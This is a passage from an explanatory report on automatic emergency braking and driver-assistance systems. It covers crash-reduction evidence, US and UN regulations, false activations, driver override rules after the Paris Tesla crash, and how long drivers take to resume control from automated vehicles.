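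Data from older cars allow a rough separation of the warning's effect from that of the braking. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research body funded by US insurers, compared police-reported crash rates for cars with a warning alone and cars with both a warning and AEB. Cars with the warning alone had 27% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead than cars with neither, and cars with both had 50% fewer. On these figures, out of every 100 such crashes, the warning could prevent 27, a bit more than half of the total benefit, and automatic braking could prevent another 23, roughly a third of those that remained. The cars in the two groups differed in other ways, so the split is only approximate, but it suggests that automatic braking prevents a substantial number of crashes that a warning can't, which fits with the reaction times in the previous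 section.

The evidence for lane systems is similar but weaker. In PARTS's data, lane departure warning alone had no clear effect on crashes in which a single car left the road. Cars with it had 2% fewer of these crashes, but the interval included zero. Cars that could also steer back towards the lane had 5.3% fewer. The two intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

### Why the results for pedestrians are so much weaker

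In PARTS's data, cars with pedestrian AEB had 4,173 injury crashes with people outside a vehicle. If the system is 8.5% effective, they would have had about 4,560 without it, so it prevented around 390, compared with 111,000 for crashes with the vehicle ahead. For crashes involving serious injury or death, the estimated number prevented is about 140, with a confidence interval from about 20 to 275. The system most likely helps, but these data can't show whether it helps a little or a fair amount.

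AEB is most effective in rear-end crashes and least effective in crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. The weaker result for pedestrians and cyclists is more worrying because about 30% of those crashes in this group caused a serious injury or a death, compared with fewer than 1% of the rear-end crashes. PARTS left out pedestrian crashes without an injury, which often go unreported, but over 90% of the recorded pedestrian crashes involved some injury, so leaving out the rest changes the comparison only slightly.

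Part of the explanation is probably that the task is harder, because a pedestrian's path is much less predictable than that of a car ahead, which is large, reflects radar well and generally stays in its lane. The comparison may also contribute. Some cars without pedestrian AEB had ordinary AEB, so the 8.5% measures what pedestrian detection adds. The control crash may also be less suitable here, since being hit from behind reflects time spent among other vehicles, which isn't quite the same as time spent around people crossing the road.

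Cicchino found a larger benefit in a 2022 study, in which cars with pedestrian AEB had about 27% fewer pedestrian crashes. But she found no evidence that the system worked on dark roads without street lighting, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or while the car was turning. Most US pedestrian deaths occur in the dark, so a system that works mainly in daylight and under street lamps would fail to protect many of the people most at risk.

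PARTS found no statistically significant effect of light on how well pedestrian AEB works. This does little to contradict the evidence that it works less well at night because, as PARTS notes, an analysis of so few crashes could easily have missed a real difference. The gap between PARTS's estimate of 8.5% and the other study's 27% is harder to explain. The two studies covered different vehicles, states and years, and nobody has yet shown which of these matters most. PARTS covered far more vehicles, which is a reason to give its lower figure more weight, but the safest reading is that pedestrian AEB prevents between a small share and a quarter of these crashes, and is least effective at night.

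Current cars may do better. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) explains that the institute began rating pedestrian detection in 2019 and later added night tests, which gave carmakers a reason to improve detection in the dark. PARTS's estimates of pedestrian AEB's effectiveness are higher for model years 2020 to 2023 than for earlier ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

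### Older drivers, curves and wintry roads

AEB could do much worse than its 49.1% average in some conditions. PARTS looked for these in a second study, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), which examined 495,253 crashes in which a car hit the vehicle ahead to find the conditions in which an unusually large share of those cars had AEB. The share was higher than expected among older drivers, on curved roads, and on wintry or otherwise slippery surfaces. A similar analysis of 7,447 crashes with pedestrians and cyclists found that cars with pedestrian AEB were overrepresented when the person hit was aged 15 to 19.

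Cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) can account for a larger share of older drivers' crashes than of younger drivers' crashes even if the system works equally well for both, because older drivers may be more likely to have it. As an invented example, suppose AEB halves rear-end crashes for everyone, but 60% of older drivers' cars have it and only 40% of younger drivers' cars do. Of every 100 rear-end crashes that the older group would have had without any AEB, 70 still happen, 30 of them in AEB cars. Of every 100 in the younger group, 80 still happen, 20 of them in AEB cars. AEB cars then account for 43% of the older drivers' crashes and 25% of the younger drivers' crashes.

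PARTS also looked at control crashes, which should reveal a difference as simple as that one, but other differences could remain. For instance, the study did not account for improvements in AEB between 2015 and 2023, so if older drivers tend to keep their cars longer, they may have had earlier versions of the system. PARTS describes its results as associations and says it did not examine effectiveness directly.

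There is still reason to take them seriously, because the November 2025 study, which did estimate effectiveness, also found AEB less effective for older drivers, on curves, on roads that weren't dry, in bad weather and in the dark. It was also less effective in full-size pickups and fleet vehicles. The agreement is encouraging but isn't independent confirmation, since both studies use the same carmakers' records and the same 16 states. PARTS also tested each condition separately, so a result for bad weather may partly reflect wet roads.

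For curves and snow, at least, a physical explanation is easy to find. On a bend, the vehicle straight ahead of the sensor may be in another lane, and the vehicle the car could hit may come into view late. On packed snow, a car might manage only 2 m/s² of braking. At 50 km/h it would then need about 48 metres to stop instead of 12, and would have to begin braking about three and a half seconds before impact. Many systems wait until the last second or so to avoid false activations, so they could only make such a crash less severe. In the German junction simulations described earlier, overestimating the road's grip was among the main reasons that AEB braked too late.

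The results for older drivers are harder to explain. One possible explanation, which neither study can test, is that older drivers respond more slowly to the warning. That would reduce the combined benefit of warning and braking even if the braking worked just as well.

### What the US standard will require, and when

These results come from systems that carmakers designed largely to their own specifications. In 2016, twenty manufacturers promised IIHS and NHTSA to put AEB in at least 95% of their new vehicles. They met the last part of that promise, for vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, in 2026. To meet the pledge's standard in tests at 12 and 25 mph, a car only had to slow by at least 10 mph in one test or 5 mph in both, so a car that slowed from 25 to 15 mph and then hit the target could qualify. Many current systems do far better, according to IIHS, but buyers have no guarantee of it.

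Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA issued in May 2024, would provide one. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* summarises its main requirements:

| | The 2016 pledge | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Lose 5 or 10 mph in low-speed tests | Avoid contact at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Detect them in daylight and darkness |
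| Highest speed at which AEB must brake | No requirement | 90 mph for a vehicle, 45 mph for a pedestrian |

Avoiding a collision is much harder than braking before one. The system must avoid touching the vehicle ahead at 62 mph, but at 90 mph it only has to brake. In the fastest avoidance tests, the driver also brakes, but too gently to stop in time. If the driver doesn't brake, the car must avoid contact at up to 50 mph. In one of the pedestrian tests, the person steps out from behind an obstruction. These requirements are considerably stricter than the original United Nations rule.

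Carmakers object that the standard will force cars to brake when their drivers don't want them to. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large manufacturers, asked NHTSA to reconsider the standard in June 2024. In November, NHTSA clarified the rules on warning signals, corrected an error in the test with the obstructed pedestrian, and refused the other requests. The Alliance sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold in February while the new administration reviewed the rule. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, which carries a Reuters report, presents the industry's arguments that avoiding contact at 62 mph is unrealistic with available technology, that cars that meet the standard will behave erratically and confuse drivers, and that manufacturers may withdraw some models from sale.

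The mechanics of braking and steering partly support this objection. At 50 mph (80 km/h), a driver can still swerve around a stationary vehicle for about half a second after it is too late to stop. A system that waited until the driver's last chance to steer would therefore fail the test at that speed. But most vehicles ahead are moving, which shortens the braking distance, and many drivers who come that close to a stopped car aren't planning to swerve because they haven't seen it.

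On 24 November 2026 NHTSA moved to give the industry more time. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* has a headline that makes the change sound final, and Land Line's *NHTSA* tells readers that major carmakers now have until September 2031. Neither is quite right. NHTSA has published a proposal, on which anyone may comment for 60 days after it appears in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Until NHTSA adopts a final rule, the deadlines in force are the existing ones:

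| | Deadline in force | Proposed deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Major carmakers | 1 September 2029 | 1 September 2031 |
| Small-volume manufacturers, final-stage manufacturers and alterers | 1 September 2030 | 1 September 2032 |

The proposal would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and specify how to test whether a car detects a fault in its own AEB. NHTSA is asking for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking, so the standard's content may change as well as its date.

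As evidence, NHTSA cites preliminary tests of model year 2025 vehicles under its safety rating programme, in which AEB had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The claim is hard to weigh because the announcement gives no pass rates, speeds or number of models. The results could mean that most cars slow to a crawl before touching the target at 60 mph, or that most fail to detect a pedestrian at night, which are very different problems. The notice itself, as quoted by Land Line, is more cautious. NHTSA sees "uncertainty in whether the fleet can comply" by 2029, and fears that carmakers could be unable to certify some vehicles, which would make them illegal to sell.

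Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, arguing that carmakers had more than five years to prepare and that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. The group also finds it odd that the government is delaying the rule while hurrying driverless vehicles onto the road, since they rely on automatic braking too. It opposes any weakening of the requirements at a time when 39,254 people a year die in US motor vehicle crashes, over 21% more than in 2011.

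The 90% figure doesn't really rebut NHTSA's argument, because a car's AEB can meet the 2016 pledge and still fall far short of the standard. The comparison with driverless vehicles is only partly fair, because they usually carry many more sensors than a family car. But the point about five years of preparation is reasonable. Carmakers plan their models years ahead, and a deadline that moves whenever the technology is behind schedule gives them less reason to catch up.

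NHTSA has estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, at an annual cost of 354 million dollars. It expects the benefits over the vehicles' lifetimes to exceed the costs by 5.82 to 7.26 billion dollars. The deaths from a two-year delay can't be calculated by doubling the annual figure, because the gains build up only as new cars replace old ones and some manufacturers will meet the standard early. A delay would do the most harm to the people whom today's systems protect least, particularly pedestrians at night. The amount of harm depends on how far current cars are from passing, which NHTSA could make much clearer by publishing the speed at which each model it tested first struck the test target.

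## When should a driver be able to overrule the car's safety systems?

Cancelling one intervention by automatic emergency braking (AEB) affects a second or two of driving, while switching the system off removes its protection for the rest of the trip. The United Nations rule requires that drivers be able to cancel an intervention, and it lets carmakers offer an off switch under certain conditions. The US standard, which will bind major carmakers from 2029 unless NHTSA delays it, bans a dedicated off switch for almost everyone and leaves much about cancelling to the carmakers.

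### What the two rules allow

The United Nations rule requires every car with AEB to let the driver interrupt both the warning and the braking. The driver can do this with any positive action that shows awareness of the emergency, such as steering, flooring the accelerator or operating the indicator. When carmakers apply for approval, they list the actions their cars accept. Seiniger (2021), of Germany's Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute, says in a presentation that drivers have this power because the systems typically brake one to two seconds before a calculated crash, and the calculation may be wrong.

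| | UN Regulation 152 | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling one intervention | The driver can do so at any time by a conscious action | No rule on what AEB must do when the driver steers |
| Off switch | Carmakers may fit one if it takes at least two deliberate actions and does not work above 10 km/h | Carmakers may not fit one, except for vehicles that police forces own |
| After a restart | AEB comes back on | AEB comes back on, except in low-range four-wheel drive |
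| Switching itself off | Possible in some situations, such as off-road driving or a car wash | Possible in some situations, such as towing a trailer, with a warning light |

Many carmakers and suppliers asked the US regulator, NHTSA, to copy the UN conditions for an off switch for automatic emergency braking (AEB). NHTSA (2024) refused because nobody had shown a safety need for one, and it did not consider matching other countries' rules a good enough reason. It accepted that AEB can be harmful in some situations, since hard braking can make a car jack-knife if its trailer has no brakes, and a snowplough can block the sensors. But it expects the car to detect the trailer or plough and disable AEB itself, which takes the decision away from drivers, who might turn AEB off just because it annoys them.

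Police have a narrow exception because automatic emergency braking would interfere with some of their work. Officers sometimes deliberately drive into a suspect's car to disable it, and they follow each other closely in escorts. Ambulances and fire engines get no exception because NHTSA thinks their owners already have enough freedom to modify the vehicles.

The ban also has a gap. Many cars have a button that turns off electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, and NHTSA lets carmakers decide whether the button also turns off AEB. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warned that drivers who wanted AEB off would then turn off both. NHTSA replied that AEB would come back on at the next start. That limits the lost protection to one trip, but during that trip the driver is less protected than if the car had a separate AEB switch.

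### Could AEB take away a safer way out?

The carmakers' more serious objection is about braking at high speed. A car traveling at 50 mph can avoid touching a stopped vehicle only if it starts braking while its driver could still steer around it, as the earlier calculation of the last moments to brake and to steer showed. Honda and Nissan told NHTSA that the standard does not account for this trade-off, and the Alliance argued that braking at high speed may deprive the driver of the safer choice.

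NHTSA was not persuaded that steering is safer than braking. A swerve works only if there is another lane with enough room and the driver can handle the car at that speed. NHTSA would expect a driver to brake first. It also pointed out that the standard does not specify what automatic emergency braking must do when the driver steers.

This last point answers much of the objection, since a carmaker that wants to protect the driver's choice can let a firm turn of the wheel cancel the braking. But tyres that are already braking hard have little grip left for steering, so the system would have to release the brakes very quickly. NHTSA's three conditions are also based on reasoning about what a swerve requires, and they aren't evidence of how often drivers who meet them avoid a crash.

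Honda raised a related problem with roads that curve left past a car parked on the right. The parked car is briefly straight ahead, and a system that has to decide early may brake for it. NHTSA answered that a car with good enough technology can detect the shape of the road, and that the standard shouldn't be lowered to suit weaker systems. The agency left carmakers responsible for any false activations that amount to a defect. Whether that is fair depends on how common false activations are in the cars people drive now.

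### How often does AEB brake for nothing?

The best-documented American case shows how much the numbers can change during an inquiry. When NHTSA began looking at Freightliner Cascadia trucks in May 2023, it had 18 complaints and no reports of crashes or injuries. By October 2025, after obtaining Daimler's records, it had the 347 reports mentioned earlier, including 13 involving an alleged injury. By then the inquiry covered an estimated 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks, so there was about one report for every 720 trucks.

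Some of the trucks in that inquiry had Daimler's Detroit Assurance system, and others of the same models and years had OnGuard, from the supplier Wabco. The three versions of Detroit Assurance failed at similar rates, while OnGuard had a significantly lower rate of claims. If the complaints came mainly from drivers who misunderstood AEB, the make of the system should have mattered much less.

NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it examines how often a fault occurs and how dangerous it is. The analysis was still open in April 2026, when NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026) asked Daimler for its false activation rates and for every driver action that overrides the braking. It also asked how far the driver must press the accelerator, and whether the driver must first release it completely.

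Complaints about passenger cars have grown in the same way. The Honda inquiry covered more than 1.7 million vehicles and had 278 complaints when it opened in February 2022, according to a 2023 Associated Press report in Newsday. NHTSA later counted 1,294 for the CR-V and Accord. More than 750 Tesla owners had complained of false braking by 2023, although their cars were using driver assistance at the time. An open investigation does not establish that the vehicles are defective, and complaints rise with publicity as well as with faults. Paccar's recall, by contrast, is based on a software error that the company identified.

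### Missed braking and false braking

Carmakers can nearly always reduce false activations of automatic emergency braking (AEB) by raising the certainty required before it brakes, but the system will then miss more real emergencies. This tradeoff is difficult because harmless moments are so much more common than dangerous ones.

Suppose 10,000 cars face 100 real emergencies in a year, along with 10 million moments that briefly look like emergencies but aren't, or about three a day for each car. Engineers can choose a sensitive setting or a cautious one that intervenes less readily.

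| | Sensitive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real emergencies in which it brakes | 95% | 80% |
| Share of harmless moments in which it brakes | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Real emergencies in which it brakes | 95 | 80 |
| False activations | 10,000 | 500 |

The sensitive system correctly ignores 99.9% of harmless moments but still produces more than a hundred false activations for every real emergency it catches. Each driver experiences about one false activation a year, and most drivers will never see the system prevent a crash.

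Suppose that 30% of owners switch off the sensitive system and 5% switch off the cautious one. The sensitive system then brakes in about 67 of the 100 emergencies and the cautious one in 76, so the system that looked better on the test track protects fewer people. The sensitive system loses its advantage once about a fifth of its owners switch it off, if the share switching off the cautious one stays at 5%.

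In its comments to NHTSA, the National Automobile Dealers Association cited a Consumer Reports survey in which only 59% of respondents were satisfied with their automatic emergency braking. That figure doesn't show how many of the other 41% had switched the system off, or would if they could.

Banning the switch brings the sensitive system back to braking in 95 emergencies, but the 10,000 false activations remain. Which setting is better then depends on how often a false activation causes a crash. In the example, the sensitive system brakes in 15 more emergencies but also has 9,500 more false activations. If each of those 15 emergencies would otherwise have been a crash, the sensitive system is still better unless more than about one in 630 false activations causes an equally severe crash.

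Complaint figures can't show how often unwarranted braking leads to a crash. In the Freightliner inquiry, 24 of the 347 reports (7%) involved a crash, but a driver whose truck slowed by five miles per hour for no reason is much less likely to report it than one who was hit from behind. Recorded data on every activation of automatic emergency braking would give a far better estimate.

Honda and the dealers also argued that banning the switch could lead to substantially more false activations. NHTSA didn't accept this, and regarded false activations as an engineering problem for the makers of weaker systems to solve. Its view has some merit, because owners who can switch off a poor system may simply go without its protection, while those who can't will complain to the carmaker. But they have to put up with the false braking until the carmaker fixes it, so being able to cancel a single intervention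 becomes more important.

### How an accelerator cancelled the brakes in Paris

A fatal crash in Paris shows how that power can go wrong. On the evening of 11 December 2021, an off-duty taxi driver was driving his family in a Tesla Model 3 without using Autopilot, its driver assistance system. On the Avenue d'Ivry, where the limit was 30 km/h, automatic emergency braking (AEB) slowed the car sharply. *Rapport d'enquête technique sur l'accident d'un véhicule électrique* (2024), by BEA-TT, the French bureau that investigates land transport accidents, concludes that this was probably a false activation, because the driver reported no obstacle and the camera recordings showed none.

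The driver probably mistook AEB for the car's regenerative braking, which slows an electric car when the driver eases off the accelerator. He pressed the accelerator hard to keep the car from stopping, which cancelled AEB and made the car accelerate. He panicked and kept his foot down for about 20 seconds, apparently believing he was pressing the brake. The car entered a cycle path, killed a cyclist at 118 km/h and hit street furniture at 140 km/h, injuring around twenty people, according to BEA-TT's *Paris 13th*.

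Tesla gave the investigators the exact conditions under which a driver can cancel AEB in this car:

| Control | What cancels the braking |
|---|---|
| Accelerator | Pressing it beyond 90% of its travel, or more than 50% beyond its position when AEB began |
| Steering wheel | Turning it faster than 200 degrees per second, or more than 50 degrees from its position when AEB began |
| Brake pedal | Releasing it half a second or more after AEB began |

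The system behaved as Tesla had designed it to, but it could not establish whether the driver knew that AEB was active. The car gave a brief warning sound as it began to brake, but only a passenger heard it, and the driver saw no message on the screen. The UN rule treats flooring the accelerator as evidence that the driver knows AEB is active, but this driver did not know.

BEA-TT recommended that Tesla stop the accelerator from cancelling automatic emergency braking, and that the French government ask the UN to remove the driver's power to interrupt such braking altogether. It argues that drivers have no time to make a considered decision to override it, because they need about a second to detect a hazard, identify it, decide and act, while the system is supposed to brake only when a collision is imminent. It also finds the accelerator a strange choice of override control, because pressing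 it in a real emergency drives the car towards the obstacle.

The second argument is better. The first holds only if AEB is right to brake, and in Paris it was probably wrong. The investigators concede that there was no reason to keep braking that evening, but treat the false activation as a separate reliability problem. Their reasoning also supports a weaker recommendation than the one they make, since they say it would be preferable to keep letting drivers cancel AEB by steering or braking.

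### What has changed in the UN rules

The French ministry responsible rejected the proposal to remove the driver's power to override the system, arguing that a safety system must not be able to prevent a driver from controlling the vehicle by conscious actions (DGEC, 2025). It proposed instead to define "conscious" more precisely. The present wording requires an action showing that the driver is aware of the emergency, which makes little sense in a false activation, when there is no emergency. DGEC wants the test to be whether the driver is aware of the automatic braking, and thinks the sudden press in Paris should not have cancelled the braking under that test.

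France took the matter to the UN's working party on automated and connected vehicles (GRVA) in September 2025. *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks these negotiations, records that the French market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports about automatic emergency braking (AEB). The international carmakers' association, OICA, replied that pressing the accelerator is one way a driver can suppress unwanted braking. It noted that the Tesla had reached 140 km/h in a city and questioned whether the AEB rules were the main cause of the death.

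OICA has a point, because BEA-TT says the main cause was the driver's failure to realise which pedal he was pressing, and lists the cancelling of AEB only as a contributing factor. But the car reached 140 km/h after the accelerator cancelled the braking, and BEA-TT says it would have stopped if the braking had not been cancelled.

In January 2026, GRVA set up a new group on automatic emergency braking, led by Germany and Japan. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEBS2) reports to GRVA*, its tasks include improving detection of pedestrians at night, avoiding collisions at higher speeds, and investigating whether false activations can be avoided. The group's text is due by September 2028. These aims conflict because tougher tests risk more false activations, as OICA warned when the group began. At its November 2026 meeting in Tokyo, the group agreed that night tests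 with pedestrians were a priority, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

A smaller change concerns cars in which switching off stability control also switches off AEB. The UN rule requires two deliberate actions to switch off AEB directly, but in some cars a driver could lose it with a single action this way. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 6 to the 02 series of amendments* (2026) describes an amendment that requires two deliberate actions in this case too. GRVA sent it for a vote in June 2026. A matching change for cars approved under older versions of the rule went forward for a vote in November, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Comments on GRVA/2026/21* (2026). Requiring a second action protects drivers who want to spin the wheels on snow and don't realise that the stability control button also turns off AEB, though it won't stop anyone determined to drive without AEB.

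### When the driver presses the wrong pedal

The driver in Paris needed the car to overrule him. Pressing the accelerator while meaning to brake is called pedal misapplication, and it can happen to people who know which pedal is which. BEA-TT relies on a 1989 review by the psychologist Richard Schmidt, who distinguished choosing the wrong action from carrying out the right one badly. People usually notice a wrong choice quickly. In the second kind of error, the driver correctly decides to brake but the foot lands in the wrong place, much as a practised basketball player sometimes misses an easy shot.

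Schmidt also explains why the error can last. Once drivers begin a well-practised movement, they turn their attention to the traffic and ignore the sensations from their foot. When the car surges forward, the driver is sure his foot is on the brake and concludes that the brakes have failed. Panic then narrows his attention further, and he is unlikely to think of lifting his foot, which would solve the problem. The Paris driver still steered between concrete barriers and parked bicycles for much of those 20 seconds.

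BEA-TT suspects that electric cars may make the error more likely. Strong regenerative braking lets a driver in town do almost everything with the accelerator, so the driver gets less practice with the brake pedal. BEA-TT presents this as a hypothesis because it had no studies to test the idea.

Acceleration control for pedal error is designed to catch this mistake. If sensors detect an obstacle close in front of or behind the car and the driver presses the accelerator hard towards it, the car limits its power. UN Regulation No. 175 (United Nations, 2024) covers these systems. It has been in force since June 2025 and has 59 parties.

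The case for letting the machine intervene is strong here because the distances are so short. Suppose a car is standing five metres from a shop window when its driver floors the accelerator. If the car accelerates at 5 m/s², it hits the glass after 1.4 seconds at about 25 km/h. Green's typical reaction time for a surprised driver is 1.5 seconds, so a driver who reacted that quickly would still be too late. A car that withholds power from the start doesn't rely on the driver to correct the mistake. If the system has misread the situation, the car usually moves off slowly, which is a milder error than an emergency stop on a motorway but could still be dangerous for a driver trying to clear a junction or a level crossing.

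Japan pressed for the UN rule on pedal error, and most of the evidence for the size of the problem comes from there. Older drivers in Japan are eight times more likely than other generations to press the wrong pedal, according to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*. According to GlobalAutoRegs, South Korea said during the 2022 UN debate that data from crash recorders had shown similar cases, and Germany also reported some. Germany added that systems to counter pedal error needed regulation because they could override the driver, and France asked about false positives.

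These figures and cases show that drivers make this error and which drivers are most prone to it, but not how many crashes acceleration control prevents. Measuring that would require a comparison like the one PARTS made for AEB. Acceleration control also depends on detecting something close to the car, so a driver who presses the wrong pedal on an open road may be travelling fast before there is anything to detect.

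### Telling an override from a mistake

When a driver floors the accelerator with an obstacle ahead, many AEB systems treat this as a sign that the driver has seen the obstacle and wants to proceed, while acceleration control treats it as a mistake. Either can be right, depending on the situation, so designers of a car with both systems have to decide which takes priority. Germany's list of possible work for GRVA, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025), includes considering the two systems together.

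How far the driver presses the accelerator is a poor guide to whether he means to override the automatic braking. A high threshold such as Tesla's 90% prevents a light touch from cancelling the braking, but it doesn't prevent the most dangerous mistake, in which a panicking driver presses the accelerator as hard as he can because he believes it is the brake.

NHTSA's question to Daimler suggests another test, in which the driver must release the accelerator and press it again to override AEB. This would prevent a foot that was already pressing the pedal, or that sudden braking had thrown forward, from cancelling AEB. It would help less with pedal misapplication, because a driver trying to brake usually lifts off the accelerator first, then presses it again by mistake.

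Designers could also remove the accelerator from the list of overrides, as BEA-TT wants, and rely on the steering wheel and the brake. This seems reasonable at low speed but is harder to defend on a motorway. Tesla's threshold is a 50-degree turn of the steering wheel. In a car with a wheelbase of 2.9 metres whose front wheels turn one degree for every 15 at the steering wheel, that corresponds to a curve with a radius of about 50 metres. This is a gentle turn at 30 km/h, but at 110 km/h it would require almost 19 m/s² of sideways acceleration, about twice what tyres can provide on a dry road, and the car would skid. The driver could still cancel by pressing and releasing the brake, but few people would think of that when their car is braking for no reason.

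A better rule would probably depend on the situation. At town speeds, with an object detected close ahead, the car could ignore a sudden full press of the accelerator unless the driver also steers or presses again after a clear warning. At motorway speeds, where a needless stop endangers the people behind, the accelerator could work as it does now. The Paris crash also shows the limit of this approach. AEB had apparently detected something that wasn't there, so a rule based on its detection would have stopped the car needlessly on a city street, though that would have been far better than the crash.

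### When the machine steers and the driver holds on

Automatic emergency steering, in which the car swerves by itself to avoid a collision, makes it even harder to tell what the driver intends. A driver who does nothing during emergency braking doesn't interfere with it. During emergency steering, though, the driver's hands are normally on the wheel, and a startled driver who grips it tightly resists the car's steering without deciding to.

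Combining the driver's and the machine's steering with the weighted average from the first section can cause a collision that the machine alone could have avoided. Suppose the car needs to move two metres sideways to miss a stationary vehicle, and can do so in 0.89 seconds by accelerating sideways at 5 m/s². If the driver freezes with the wheel straight, and the driver and the machine each have half the control, the car gets only half the steering it needs. It moves about one metre in that time and hits the vehicle with part of its front.

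Giving the machine a larger share of control would let it complete the swerve, but the driver would be less able to stop a false one, which could send the car into oncoming traffic. A rule that gives the driver control whenever they apply force to the wheel has the opposite weakness, because a driver who grips the wheel in fright could cancel a necessary swerve. Mistaken braking at least keeps the car in its lane, and the driver may avoid a collision. A mistaken swerve must be corrected within a few tenths of a second, before a surprised driver can start steering.

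## Can a person take over in time when an automated vehicle fails?

In a Level 3 car, the driver may be reading, with their hands off the wheel, when a takeover request sounds, and must work out what is happening before responding. In experiments, takeover times average between two and three seconds, but some people take nearly ten times as long. At 130 km/h, a car travels 36 metres every second.

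### Why people are left with the hardest part

The problem is older than automated cars. Bainbridge (1983) described it in *Ironies of Automation*, mainly in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a process because they think the human operator is slow and unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These tend to include the rare emergencies, the hardest part of the job.

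An operator who mostly watches is badly prepared for those emergencies. Manual skills fade without practice, and the operator needs them when the process is behaving strangely. Good decisions also depend on an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge mentions operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. She also cites research in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An alarm helps, but someone still has to notice if it stops working.

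Some of this applies less to cars. Most owners of an automated car still drive it themselves part of the time, so their skills should fade more slowly. A car can also usually stop, which an aircraft in flight can't, and Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and inexpensive. But traffic allows far less time to respond than most industrial processes. She concludes that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built.

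### How long people take to resume driving

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments that reported 520 mean takeover times. These means averaged 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Each is the average for a group of people under one set of conditions, so the slowest people in each group took longer than its average. The definition of taking over also varied between experiments, and in some, pressing a button was enough.

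The most informative results come from experiments that changed one condition and kept the others the same:

| Change in conditions | Average effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time before the system reaches its limit | 1.35 s longer |
| Holding a phone, tablet or other device | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s longer |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s longer |
| Looking at something else, with hands free | 0.29 s longer |
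| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 s shorter |
| A sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 s shorter |

The results for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

People take longer to take over when they have more time, partly because they use it to check the mirrors or adjust their seat, so a long takeover time can be a sign of care. Lack of practice is more worrying, because in many experiments the same person takes over repeatedly, whereas the owner of a reliable car may go months without a request. Drivers are therefore likely to be less prepared when the system works better, as Bainbridge's argument would predict.

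Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied handovers with no emergency. They asked 26 drivers in a simulator either to watch the automated system or to read a newspaper, and to resume driving when the car prompted them. At a simulated 70 mph, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Those who were reading took longer, and their times varied more. The experiment shows that a warning based on the average driver would be too short for many people to take over at their own pace. It doesn't show that anyone needs 25 seconds in an emergency, since nobody had a reason to hurry.

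Distances at motorway speed show how early the system would have to know that it needs help:

| Time | At 100 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s, the average in the meta-analysis | 76 m | 98 m |
| 7 s, a common warning time in experiments | 194 m | 253 m |
| 10 s | 278 m | 361 m |
| 25.7 s, the slowest unhurried takeover | 714 m | 928 m |

If the automated driving system is still working, it steers and brakes over this distance, but it has to recognise the problem from that far away. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021), in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, calculate that a seven-second warning at 120 km/h requires sensors with a range of 233 metres. They ask why a car that could reliably detect an obstacle at that distance would hand control to a person instead of braking. This objection is strong for obstacles but weaker for a motorway exit or planned roadworks, which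 the car can know about from its map. In those cases, they point out, the warning could just as well be 20 seconds or longer.

De Winter and colleagues also doubt that the measured times apply to real journeys. About 96% of the studies in the meta-analysis used a simulator. Of the studies whose driving time they could find, half lasted 36 minutes or less, often with several takeovers, so participants had little opportunity to become drowsy. More recent work has similar limits. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology, drivers do a memory task at 100 km/h and receive a takeover request seven seconds before a collision site. The request comes only 30 to 60 seconds after automated driving begins. This tests the effect of distraction well enough, but not how someone responds after an uneventful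 hour.

### Touching the controls and driving well again

Takeover time ends with the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers often define as turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. A driver can do either within two seconds and still steer into the wrong lane. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, acknowledge that the 2019 meta-analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well they drove afterwards.

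Getting ready to drive and deciding what to do also seem to depend on different things. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who were more aware of the situation looked back at the road and switched mode sooner, but their awareness explained much less about when they made their first deliberate input. A system that only checks for hands on the wheel and eyes on the road could therefore classify the driver as ready too early.

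Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and proposed a simple formula for the warning a driver needs:

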